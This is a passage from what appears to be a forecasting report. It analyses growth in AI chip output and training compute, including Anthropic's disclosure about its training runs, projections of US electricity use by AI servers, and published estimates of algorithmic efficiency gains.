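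Roadmaps look furthest ahead but contain the least information about quantities. Industry roadmaps describe the manufacturing techniques that engineers expect to become practical. Vendor roadmaps announce the next generations of chips, with approximate dates and peak speeds. Forecasters can use them to predict speed per chip, but they also need volumes and prices to predict output, and products often arrive late. Sales figures take time to appear even after a launch. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia recently began shipping its Rubin chips but had recorded no revenue from them by the end of its July quarter.

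Shipment estimates come closest to the quantity of interest if they measure computing power and not just units. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Somala and You, 2026) estimates that the number of chips Broadcom supplied for Google rose by about 65%, to 800,000, from the second to the third quarter of 2026. Their total computing power doubled because the newer chips were faster. A forecast of growth in "chip sales" could therefore resolve very differently depending on whether sales are measured in units or computing power.

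### Output that doubles every nine months

Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power sold per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It had grown about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

The result fits Epoch AI's figures on spending. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital expenditure by about 70% a year, and a dollar buys about 30% more computing power each year. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.3 gives 2.2-fold annual growth, a little below the estimate from chip sales. By the same calculation, a forecaster who expects spending to level off would predict growth of only 30% a year.

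A finding from early 2026 concerns the stock of computing capacity rather than output, which explains its apparent inconsistency with the nine-month figure. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that total available capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *global ai compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1, equivalent to a doubling time of six to eight months. The period since 2022 includes the surge of 2023. Growth of the stock has since slowed towards that of output, as expected when most of the stock was bought recently. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists 2.6-fold growth in total compute capacity over the latest year.

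As with time horizons, overestimating every figure by the same factor would not affect the doubling time, but an error that changes over time would. If the figure for early 2024 were 20% too low and the one for mid-2026 were 20% too high, actual growth would be about 2.1-fold a year and the doubling time 11 months. If the errors were reversed, it would be about eight months. Epoch AI has seen signs that growth slowed further within this period, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before customers could buy Rubin chips.

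Past growth is much less uncertain than growth over the next few years. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If that total grows 2.5-fold a year, it will reach about two billion by the end of 2030, and the 100 million that Sevilla and colleagues allowed for one training run would be 5% of it. If it grows 1.7-fold a year, it will reach only about 280 million, and the same run would need over a third of it. Given recent sales, chips look less likely to be the tightest limit in 2030, unless growth slows sharply.

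### From chips sold to chips in use

A chip also has to be installed before it can be used for training, and this delay matters because supply is growing fast. If installation takes three months, the chips operating at the end of 2025 were those sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100-equivalents. If it takes six months, only about 12 million were operating. OpenAI's estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents are 11% of the larger total and 14% of the smaller. This difference largely explains why Epoch AI gives a range of 10% to 15% for OpenAI's share of the world's operating compute.

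The estimate that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 has better support than most. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at that time. Epoch AI converted this into chips using their power ratings and an assumed mix of chip models, which works out to 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. It checked the result against press reports that OpenAI had spent $16 billion on cloud computing that year. If OpenAI's fleet grew steadily from 400,000 to 1.7 million over the year, that spending comes to about $2 per H100-equivalent per hour, a plausible rental price. The estimate for Anthropic, a million or more, is less certain because it relies on one known site and an internal OpenAI memo about Anthropic's power capacity.

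OpenAI and Anthropic can increase their compute faster than the world does only while other users hold a large share of it. In Epoch AI's example, the two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the world total triples. They would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, their compute could not keep growing much faster than the world total. A forecaster who extends the recent growth in training compute to 2030 therefore assumes either that chip output will accelerate or that companies will devote more of their chips to a single run.

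### Anthropic's disclosure

A company's training runs can use far less compute than its stock of chips would allow. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, adds that many of the models had used far less, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish.

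Performing 10^26 operations takes a tiny share of what Anthropic's hardware can do. A million H100-equivalents running at 40% of their nominal speed perform that many in about three days. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts Anthropic's bill for chips, data centres and related infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. Even at the tournament superforecasters' pessimistic price for 2024, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million, or 1.4% of that quarter's bill.

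Most of the remaining compute goes to serving customers or to research, including experiments, generating synthetic training data and reinforcement learning. Kaplan still thinks compute may be the most important resource for AI research, but attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Kaplan also thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10^26 operations.

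Outside estimators started revising their figures within a day. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, at *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov explained how an earlier guess of 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 series had come about. Nesov had worked out the model's size from the prices that Anthropic charges and the profit it probably makes, assuming that it used its chips efficiently. The calculation again multiplies six operations by the number of parameters and the number of tokens:

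| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters active for each token | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Implied training compute | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |

The model's size enters the compute calculation twice, because the number of tokens is itself a multiple of the number of parameters. Reducing the size by 31% halves the compute, and halving the tokens per parameter halves it again. Each change is modest and would be hard to detect from outside, but together they reduce the estimate by a factor of four. An uncertainty range that allowed for an error of a factor of two in either direction would not have included the result.

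Nesov pointed out that Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models, so the strongest ones could still have larger training runs. Nesov considers 3 × 10^26 possible for Fable 5.0. For a larger model, whose training Anthropic has postponed to January 2027, Nesov lowered the forecast from 6 × 10^27 to about 1.5 × 10^27. This second revision is also a factor of four, although Anthropic had disclosed nothing about that model's compute, because the new information about smaller models changed Nesov's view of the whole range of sizes.

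Other estimators should make a similar adjustment, but ranges inferred from chips and spending should extend further downwards than upwards. Chips and spending limit how large a training run could have been, but give almost no information about how far below that limit it was. For a leading model whose developer has disclosed nothing, a best estimate of 3 × 10^26 should now come with a lower end well below 10^26. How far this applies beyond Anthropic is uncertain. The seven highest estimates in Epoch AI's database are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google, which may train larger models. But if the estimate for GPT-6 Astra were also four times too high, the largest known run would be Grok 4's, unless that estimate is too high as well. The record would then have grown at most about 2.5-fold a year since GPT-4.

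Forecasts of how many models exceed a threshold are especially sensitive to such errors. Epoch AI's 2025 report projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with about 10 in the conservative scenario and 80 in the aggressive one. A model estimated at 3 × 10^26 operations would drop out of this count if its true compute was 7 × 10^25. The count would also miss models above the threshold if estimators had no compute figure for them. Either error could change the total by several models even if developers did nothing differently.

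Anthropic's statement is limited as evidence because it gives an upper bound for a group of models, not a figure for each one, and because it suits the company's argument that laws should not rely on a threshold of 10^26. But Anthropic has better information than any outside estimator, and a false statement would be risky for a company that has agreed to let independent evaluators work inside it. A forecast that names Epoch AI's database as its resolution source should therefore state whether a developer's later disclosure replaces an estimate, and define which operations count. According to a clarification that backslashN cites, Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning as well as initial training. If a developer uses one model to write the training data for another, excluding that computation could make the recorded size of the run much smaller.

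## Electricity used by AI

Members of the LEAP panel also forecast the share of US electricity that will go to training and running AI. The median expert answered 7% for 2030 and 12% for 2040, after seeing a baseline of 1.0% for 2024. Total US electricity use is well measured, at about 4,100 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours) in 2024, but nobody measures AI's share, so the 1.0% baseline is also an estimate.

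### A baseline that no meter records

An electricity meter records a data centre's total use without separating AI from other computing, so analysts infer AI's share from the equipment inside. Murphy and colleagues told panelists that no official figures existed and defined AI's use as the electricity consumed by servers specialised for AI, whatever those servers are running. This definition includes a video site's recommendation system if it runs on such servers, but excludes a small language model running on an ordinary server.

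*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), an update from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, provides a rough check on the 1.0%. Its inventory includes 4.2 million servers with AI chips running in the United States in 2024. If each drew one kilowatt on average, they used 37 TWh, or 0.9% of the country's electricity. One kilowatt is reasonable because the laboratory estimates 950 watts for servers with custom-designed AI chips. But an average of 0.7 kilowatts would give 0.6%, and 1.4 kilowatts would give 1.3%.

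The laboratory's central estimate is that all American data centres will use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of the country's electricity. AI servers account for 55% of that, or 6.5% of the country's electricity. Including cooling and power losses in their buildings raises the share to about 7.4%. The panel's 7% lies between these two figures, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because panelists saw the laboratory's previous forecast, among others, when they answered.

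### Published ranges for 2030

That previous forecast came from a report to Congress that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory announced in December 2024. Panelists also saw a range from the National Academies of Sciences. In February 2026 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which the power industry funds, published new scenarios about 60% higher than those of two years earlier, according to Marshall (2026), in *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*. All of these cover data centres as a whole:

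| Forecast | Year | Share of American electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley laboratory, 2024 report | 2028 | 6.7–12% |
| National Academies, 2025 | 2030 | 4.6–9.1% |
| EPRI, 2026 | 2030 | 9–17% |
| Berkeley laboratory, 2026 update | 2030 | 9.5–15.3% |

To get the laboratory's ranges, the analysts set every uncertain input to its lowest value for one end and to its highest value for the other. Smith and colleagues call this a stress test and attach no probability to it. The ranges are therefore not 50% or 90% ranges, and a single outcome outside them would be hard to interpret.

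An outcome outside the laboratory's range of 521–843 TWh is quite possible. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, uses a similar method, but its central forecast in 2025 was that American data centres would use about 430 TWh in 2030, which is below that range. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to different assumptions about how many servers and chips companies will install. Under LEAP's rules, the organisers resolve the question using credible reports from sources such as the US Energy Information Administration, the IEA or peer-reviewed publications. If the reports for 2030 differ as much as these forecasts do, the organisers' choice of report could matter more than the accuracy of the panelists' forecasts.

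The percentages are also hard to compare, because the forecasters divide by different totals. Smith and colleagues put EPRI's range at roughly 390–800 TWh, which is 9–17% of American electricity if the total is 4,300–4,700 TWh. The laboratory divides by about 5,500 TWh, a forecast from the body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid. In that forecast, electricity use outside data centres grows by 24% in six years. If it grew half as fast, the laboratory's 649 TWh would be 12.9% of the total instead of 11.8%.

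The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* estimated that data centres worldwide used 415 TWh in 2024 and would use 945 TWh in 2030. Its scenarios for 2035 range from about 700 TWh, if companies adopt AI slowly and construction stalls, to more than 1,700 TWh. A year later, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* raised the 2030 forecast only slightly, to 950 TWh.

### From chips to terawatt-hours

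Both organisations calculate electricity use from the bottom up. They begin with estimates of how many chips companies have bought, derived much like those for training compute, and work out how many servers hold them. Each year's new servers join the stock, and the laboratory assumes that AI servers leave it after five years. The rest is two multiplications:

average power = rated power × (U × busy share + (1 − U) × idle share)

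annual electricity = servers × average power × 8,760 hours × overhead

Rated power is the most power a server can draw. U is utilisation, the share of its computing capacity that the server uses over the year. The busy share is the fraction of rated power the server draws when working, and the idle share is the fraction it draws when waiting. Overhead is the building's total electricity use divided by that of its computing equipment.

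The laboratory expects nearly 19 million AI servers in 2030. It assumes 80% utilisation for training models and 20% for answering users' requests (inference). About a fifth of the power goes to training, so average utilisation is 32%. A server rated at 5.7 kilowatts that draws 75% of that when busy and 20% when idle would draw an average of 5.7 × (0.32 × 0.75 + 0.68 × 0.20) = 2.14 kilowatts. Multiplying by 19 million servers and 8,760 hours gives 357 TWh, and multiplying by 1.136 for overhead raises this to 405 TWh. The 5.7 kilowatts and the 75% are round values that reproduce the laboratory's total.

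The next table varies one input at a time. The low server count combines two of the laboratory's scenarios, 15% fewer chips and a four-year working life. The overhead values are illustrative, and the others come from the laboratory's scenarios.

| Input | Low | Central | High | AI electricity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers in operation | 13.6 million | 19 million | 19.5 million | 290–416 TWh |
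| Idle share of rated power | 20% | 20% | 30% | 405–479 TWh |
| Utilisation in inference | 20% | 20% | 30% | 405–453 TWh |
| Overhead | 1.10 | 1.136 | 1.20 | 392–428 TWh |
| All four | | | | 281–561 TWh |

The full range is 5–10% of American electricity. The lower end depends mostly on the number of servers, and the upper end mostly on how much power they draw during inference. In the laboratory's model, raising idle power and inference utilisation together adds 133 TWh, the largest effect of its four scenarios. Assuming 15% fewer chips lowers the estimate by 71 TWh, and assuming a shorter working life lowers it by 59 TWh.

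The evidence on idle power is thin. The estimate that idle servers draw 20% of their rated power comes from measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory, and a hardware architect at a chip maker confirmed it. However, companies that want fast responses may keep idle servers in a more active state. Some industry experts suggested that idle servers in AI data centres might draw 50% of rated power, while the laboratory's scenarios go no higher than 30%. With every other input at its central value, 50% would give 625 TWh, which is more than the result with all four inputs set high.

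Server utilisation is just as uncertain. The 2024 report assumed 40% for inference. Experts then told the laboratory that companies install enough servers for the busiest hours and leave many idle at other times, so the update uses about half that figure. Returning to 40% would raise the estimate of AI's electricity use in 2030 by 23%. Smith and colleagues note that there are still no verifiable data on utilisation, so meter readings from a sample of commercial inference servers would probably narrow the range more than another forecast of chip sales.

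Errors in the forecast number of chips matter less to the electricity forecast if they arise because chips are getting bigger. Market analysts have cut their forecasts of chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half but raised their revenue forecasts, because they now expect fewer and more powerful chips. The laboratory counts future high-end chips as multiples of one current model, Nvidia's B300, based on silicon area. Power use rises with that area, so a chip twice as large counts as two.

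### Data that could narrow the range

Several kinds of data bear on the forecast before 2030, and all of them measure something other than AI's electricity use:

| Data | What they measure | Timing | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility sales | Metered electricity by type of customer | A few months late | Mix data centres with shops and offices, and miss power generated on site |
| Federal surveys of buildings | Electricity use that operators report | Often years late | Out of date on publication, and operators may not answer |
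| Grid operators' forecasts | Expected demand in a region | Years ahead | Too high if they rely on customers' requests |
| Connection queues | Power that developers have requested | Years ahead | Far too high |
| Building permits | Approved buildings and backup generators | A year or more ahead | Include buildings that developers never finish or fill |
| Satellite images | Progress of construction | Weeks late | Don't show how many servers are running |
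| Company reports | A company's total electricity use | Months late | Combine countries and rarely separate AI |

Utility sales are the most reliable of these, and they are most useful where data centres use a large share of the electricity. Virginia is the only state where that share is already above 20%, and *Powering Intelligence* (Blanford, Wilson and colleagues) projects 39–57% by 2030. A jump in commercial sales there comes mostly from data centres, whereas a similar jump nationally could come from a hot summer.

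Satellite images help show which announced projects are being built. The IEA used them to track American data centre projects with plans for on-site gas power, and found that land clearing or construction had begun at about a fifth of them. The share is lower by capacity. Developers worldwide have proposed 70 gigawatts of on-site power and are building 5.6, according to *The IEA Weighs in* by currentclimatedp.

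Connection queues are the least reliable guide to future demand. A developer planning one data centre may ask several utilities for power and build wherever it gets an answer first, so the same project can appear in several queues. Others request power for land they hope to sell. In May 2026 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was tracking requests for about 438 gigawatts, of which 89%, or about 390 gigawatts, came from data centres, according to its *Leveraging Load Flexibility for Grid Reliability* (2026). Smith and colleagues estimate that all American data centres together will need 148 gigawatts of grid connections in 2030.

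The Texas queue also grows too fast to show how much will be built. Henry's *Large Load Update* describes an earlier 11-month period in which the requests under study nearly tripled, from just under 72 gigawatts to more than 200. For comparison, the large customers that ERCOT had approved drew at most 3.8 gigawatts at any one time in March 2025.

ERCOT's *2025 RTP Load Update* (2025) compares the power customers requested with the power they ended up using. The figures concern requests with an "officer letter", in which a utility executive vouches for a project that has no signed agreement yet. Of the power in officer letters for projects due to open in 2024, 55.4% was in service by February 2025. Data centres due to open between 2022 and 2024 drew 49.8% of what they had requested. ERCOT multiplies the two percentages, so it counts a request for 100 megawatts as 27.6 megawatts.

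The 49.8% has independent support from Smith and colleagues, who put the average use of grid connections at around 50%, because operators keep spare capacity for failures and maintenance. The 55.4% is less certain as a completion rate, since some of the missing projects were probably late. Multiplying the two percentages might also correct for the same delay twice, because a data centre that opened recently is still filling up with servers. On the other hand, officer letters cover the more credible projects, so 27.6% is probably much too high for the queue as a whole.

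Such corrections have been a political matter in Texas. State law required ERCOT to include the utilities' figures in its forecast, and S&P Global reports that in June 2025 ERCOT had to justify using lower ones to regulators. In April 2026 its preliminary forecast, again based on utilities' data, showed demand quadrupling by 2032. Utility Dive reports that ERCOT told regulators it had concerns about using this forecast for planning, which also makes it a poor basis for resolving forecasting questions. ERCOT (2026) did not expect to have an adjusted figure until mid-August, and this delayed other planning reports.

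### Earlier forecasts of computing's electricity use

In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that the internet used about 8% of American electricity, and that the digital economy would use half of the grid's electricity within a decade. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked the calculation and found that the 8% figure was about eight times too high. Mills had assumed, for instance, that a personal computer and its accessories drew a kilowatt, several times the metered figure. In 2024, data centres used 4.7% of the country's electricity.

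The US Environmental Protection Agency had a much better baseline in 2007, when it projected that servers and data centres would use more than 100 TWh by 2011 if trends continued. Smith and colleagues cite estimates of only 60–80 TWh for around 2017. A recession had slowed purchases, and companies had learned to run several virtual servers on one machine and moved work into large data centres with efficient cooling.

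Forecasters then had reason to expect that efficiency gains would keep offsetting growth. In its 2016 report, the Berkeley laboratory projected that electricity use would stay nearly flat up to 2020. By 2023, data centres were using 150–200 TWh, at least about twice as much as in 2017, partly because of AI servers that hardly existed when the laboratory made its projection.

Today's bottom-up models are much less likely to repeat the mistake of 1999, because manufacturers publish the rated power of their chips and researchers have measured how much power some of them draw in use. The models are less protected against the other two mistakes, because data on past shipments would not show a change in how companies use their servers. Power companies have to plan before this uncertainty is resolved. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating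 their impact* (2026) notes that a large gas plant takes about four years to plan and build, and an average overhead transmission line takes more than ten.

### Are today's ranges too high or too low?

The best argument that the laboratory's forecasts are too high is that its model leaves out the electricity connections that chips need. Smith and colleagues say they do not model limits on grid power or supply chains. Buyers currently wait two to three years for transformers and about five for gas turbines, and in many places residents are voting against new data centres. The IEA does consider bottlenecks, and it lowered its high scenario for the next few years because of them, despite record investment. The laboratory also assumes that every custom AI chip goes to the United States, although Google runs some of its chips in Asia and Europe. The laboratory's estimate for 2024, 192 TWh, was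 at the low end of the range it had published in December of that year, mainly because companies had bought fewer chips than analysts thought.

The opposing argument is that if AI servers run at 32% utilisation, companies can use far more electricity without adding chips or grid connections. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but that video generation and software agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. Agents can also work through the night, when people ask few questions. If they raised inference utilisation to 60%, the same 19 million servers would use about 595 TWh in 2030, nearly 11% of American electricity.

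Training could add to this. S&P Global reports an EPRI projection that the largest training run will need 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. This is weaker evidence than the argument from utilisation, because such projections depend on the same outside estimates of training compute that Anthropic's disclosure has cast doubt on.

The newest global figures don't clearly support either side. The IEA estimates that data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than the year before and in line with its forecast. That was about 1.7% of world consumption, which the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* puts at 28,600 TWh. AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity than the year before. If American AI servers had a 1.0% share in 2024 and their use also grew by 50% in 2025, it would need to grow by about 44% in each of the next five years for their share to reach 7% in 2030. The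 IEA expects use by AI-focused centres only to triple by then, or grow 25% a year, which would bring the American share to 3.3%.

LEAP's definition counts the servers but not their cooling. On that definition, the IEA's growth rates imply 3.3% and the laboratory's central estimate implies 6.5%. The panel's median of 7% is above both, but higher utilisation could easily produce a figure that high. A 50% range of about 4–8% seems defensible. The range should be wider if the forecaster doesn't know which organisation's estimate will be used to resolve the question.

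## Gains in algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency improves when models need less training compute to reach the same level of performance. If last year's methods needed 10^25 operations to reach some level and this year's need half as many, efficiency has doubled. The rate of improvement is hard to measure because developers don't retrain every new model with old methods, so analysts infer it from models that differ in both date and size. Published estimates range from about 1.2-fold to 60-fold a year, largely because they measure different things.

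### From a regression to a rate

Later work usually starts from the estimate that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) published in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, which researchers had tested on predicting text from Wikipedia or from Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. For each model they had the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D, the publication date and the loss, a measure of prediction error. They then fitted an equation of this form:

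loss = (A / N^α) × e^(−a × t) + (B / D^β) × e^(−b × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and the fit determines the constants. Loss falls as N and D grow. The two factors containing t allow a later model to have a lower loss than an earlier one with the same N and D. After (β / b) × ln 2 years, a given amount of data reduces loss as much as twice that amount did at the start, and the same calculation with α and a gives a doubling time for parameters. Compute is proportional to N times D, so the two growth rates add. By this estimate, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

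A simplified, invented example shows why the interval is so wide. Suppose a regression finds that a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.10, and that each later year lowers it by 0.045 at the same compute. One year of better methods is then worth 0.45 of a tenfold increase, or 10^0.45 = 2.8 times the compute. Suppose developers also quadruple their compute every year, so the loss falls by about 0.105 a year in total. The data determine this total much more precisely than the share due to compute. If a tenfold increase in compute really lowers the loss by only 0.08, better methods must account for more of the fall, and efficiency grows 5.2-fold a year. If the true figure is 0.12, efficiency grows only 1.9-fold a year.

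The choice of equation adds more uncertainty. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions, and the ten that predicted best give a combined interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months for the time efficiency takes to double, which corresponds to growth of 1.6-fold to 256-fold a year. All these figures cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leave out later stages such as reinforcement learning.

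### Published rates in one unit

Authors state the rate as a halving time, a factor per year, or a number of orders of magnitude (powers of ten) per year. The conversion is:

factor per year = 2^(12 / halving time in months) = 10^(orders of magnitude per year)

Halving every 8 months is therefore 2^1.5, or about 2.8-fold a year, and 6-fold a year means halving every 4.6 months.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the halving time from 2024 with a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and with an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues made from the prices of open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated the rate from benchmark scores. The last two rows of the table come from Hadshar's comparison of inputs to the Direct Approach, Epoch AI's 2023 model of when AI might transform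 the economy.

| Source | As published | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Halving every 8.4 months (4.5–14.3) | 2.7 (1.8–6.3) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | About 3-fold a year | 3 |
| Amodei | About 4-fold a year | 4 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | About 6-fold a year (1–50) | 6 (1–50) |
| Epoch AI's default | 0.35–0.75 orders of magnitude a year | 2.2–5.6 |
| Tournament superforecasters | 0.09–0.2 orders of magnitude a year | 1.2–1.6 |

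The first three rows seem to agree well, but one concerns text prediction, one concerns the price of using a model, and one is a well-informed executive's guess.

### Two ranges that do not overlap

The ranges in the last two rows don't overlap, but the size of the gap is unclear because Hadshar gives Epoch AI's default as 0.35–0.75 in one table and 0.21–0.65 in two others. The 0.21–0.65 range starts just above the superforecasters' upper end of 0.2 and overlaps with the 0.15–0.23 inferred from the tournament's experts. Epoch AI's range is an 80% interval based on past trends, while the superforecasters' range comes from their median 5th and 95th percentiles for 2024 and 2030. The superforecasters' wider level should make overlap more likely, so the difference in levels doesn't explain the gap.

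The question's wording explains much of it. The tournament asked how much training efficiency on ImageNet, a photograph classification test, would have improved since AlexNet, a 2012 model. The latest figure available to forecasters was a 44-fold improvement by May 2019, which is 0.23 orders of magnitude (1.7-fold) a year. A forecaster who expected this trend to continue unchanged would already have forecast less than 0.35 orders of magnitude a year.

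The superforecasters also expected a slowdown, with even the upper end of their range below the past trend. Some argued that such fast growth rarely lasts, or that researchers would care more about accuracy than efficiency. Others pointed out that OpenAI's public list of results was rarely updated and that nobody had been submitting entries. A forecaster could expect efficiency to keep improving and still forecast a low number, because the improvement might not be recorded.

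Estimates for image recognition also vary with the method. According to Ho and colleagues, an earlier regression across many vision models found that compute requirements halved every nine months, a fall of 0.40 orders of magnitude a year. Holding performance at AlexNet's level gave a fall of only 0.23 orders of magnitude a year.

Epoch AI and the superforecasters disagreed about whether progress would slow, but most of the gap between their ranges (0.09–0.2 and 0.35–0.75) arises because the superforecasters' range is for image recognition, as tracked by a neglected list, while Epoch AI's comes from a trend fitted to language models. The superforecasters' range should therefore not be used as a forecast for language models.

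### Gains that depend on scale

A single yearly rate assumes that a better method saves the same share of compute in small and large training runs. If the rate estimated in 2024 had held from 2014 to 2023, methods would have become about 22,000 times more efficient. Ho and colleagues warned that no pair of models in their data showed a gain that large, and that some innovations might help only at large scale.

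*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) supports that warning. It suggests that at 10^16 operations, a tiny run by current standards, the gain over a decade may have been only 20-fold, or 1.35-fold a year. Most of the gain at larger scales came from replacing the LSTM design with the transformer, which accounts for 72% of the measured improvement at 2023 levels of compute, on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from a better balance between parameters and training data.

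The 2024 paper attributed a 7.2-fold gain to the transformer, about a fifth of the total on the same scale. Its equation assumed that a transformer reduces the error by the same percentage at every size, so it could barely capture an advantage that grows with compute. The newer paper's account is more convincing on this point, and it implies that progress comes partly in rare jumps, which a forecaster can't predict by extending a smooth trend.

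Economists usually treat growth in output that labour and capital don't explain as growth in productivity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that AI researchers do the same when they attribute to algorithms any improvement that compute doesn't explain. If a new method helps only developers with a lot of compute, the improvement depends on both, but researchers who calculate it this way credit the method alone. In that case, a forecaster who expects compute growth to slow should also expect smaller gains from algorithms, instead of treating the two as independent.

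Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the sources of progress by experiment. They trained small models on different combinations of publicly available model designs and training datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 operations each. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they give about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Without the gain from better data, the rate is 1.2-fold a year. Anyone writing a forecast question about algorithmic efficiency therefore has to specify whether better data count.

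These rates probably don't apply to the largest models. Patel and Han suggest that careful filtering helps small models most, because they have little capacity to waste on poor text. Better designs may matter more at large scale, where they prevent training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. An experiment at 10^19 operations can't measure that benefit, because the old designs still work at that size.

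### Estimating the rate from benchmark scores

In their 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues found a way to separate the effect of compute from that of time. They first combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability number C for each model. They then assumed:

C = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models. Meta used the same methods and data within each family, so progress over time could not distort the estimate. With k fixed, the calculated value of b for the leading models rose by 0.297 a year. The average k was 0.168, so the yearly gain in efficiency is e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6-fold.

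| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly efficiency gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold (2–10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold (1–10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold (7–50) |

Each family has only four models, so the whole estimate depends on how scores vary with size among twelve models. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to drop it. They also lacked the data to test whether the rate depends on scale.

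Errors in estimates of training compute also affect the result. The leading models' capability number rose by about 0.55 a year. With k at 0.168, compute alone would have to grow 26-fold a year to produce that rise. If compute grew 4.5-fold, a factor of about 6 is left for efficiency gains to explain. If it grew only threefold, as the known record for training compute has since GPT-4, that factor is almost 9. Anthropic's statement that outsiders have overestimated its training compute therefore suggests faster efficiency gains, provided that the overestimates have grown over time.

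### Reaching a level first and reaching it cheaply later

Frontier progress is how much the leading models would improve each year if compute stayed the same. Ho and colleagues estimate it at about 0.3 capability units a year, roughly half the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Catch-up is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls after that model is released.

Catching up to an existing level of performance is usually faster than reaching it first, because later developers know that the level is possible, can copy published methods, and can train on a stronger model's outputs. The first developer to reach a level may also have used far more compute than necessary, which makes later models look especially efficient. Newer models may also score well without more efficient training, because test questions have leaked into their training data or because they use more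 computation on each answer.

One analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 measured catch-up by tracking the least training compute any model needed to reach each of a dozen score levels. The median reduction across levels was 16-fold a year, and the weighted average was almost 60-fold. But results for single levels ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold, and some relied on only two models on the efficiency frontier. The analyst judged the overall reduction to be 20-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. This is good evidence that catch-up is faster than the 2.7-fold estimate for pretraining, but poor evidence for any particular rate. Ho and colleagues' 2025 estimate is lower partly because they excluded models trained on a stronger model's outputs.

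Efficiency also varies widely between developers at any one time. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about one-fiftieth of the compute, at a cost of about $0.5 million. If efficiency improved 6-fold a year, a 50-fold gain would take more than two years. A forecast of AI training efficiency could therefore resolve very differently depending on which developer's methods count.

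The price of using a model at a given level of performance also falls because of better algorithms, competition and cheaper hardware. To isolate the effect of algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models, which controls for competition, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. This gave their estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about 3-fold a year.

Even an adjusted price is a poor measure of training efficiency, because it also depends on the size of the model. To make a model cheaper to run, a developer can make it smaller and train it on far more data than would minimise training compute. The price of achieving a given score then falls, even though training the model took more compute. Price is the useful quantity to forecast for someone planning to buy AI services, but a forecast of the next leading model should use frontier progress.

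### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves add

Outsiders had little direct evidence about pretraining at the leading companies until November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki proposed that developers use such figures to agree on common safety limits.

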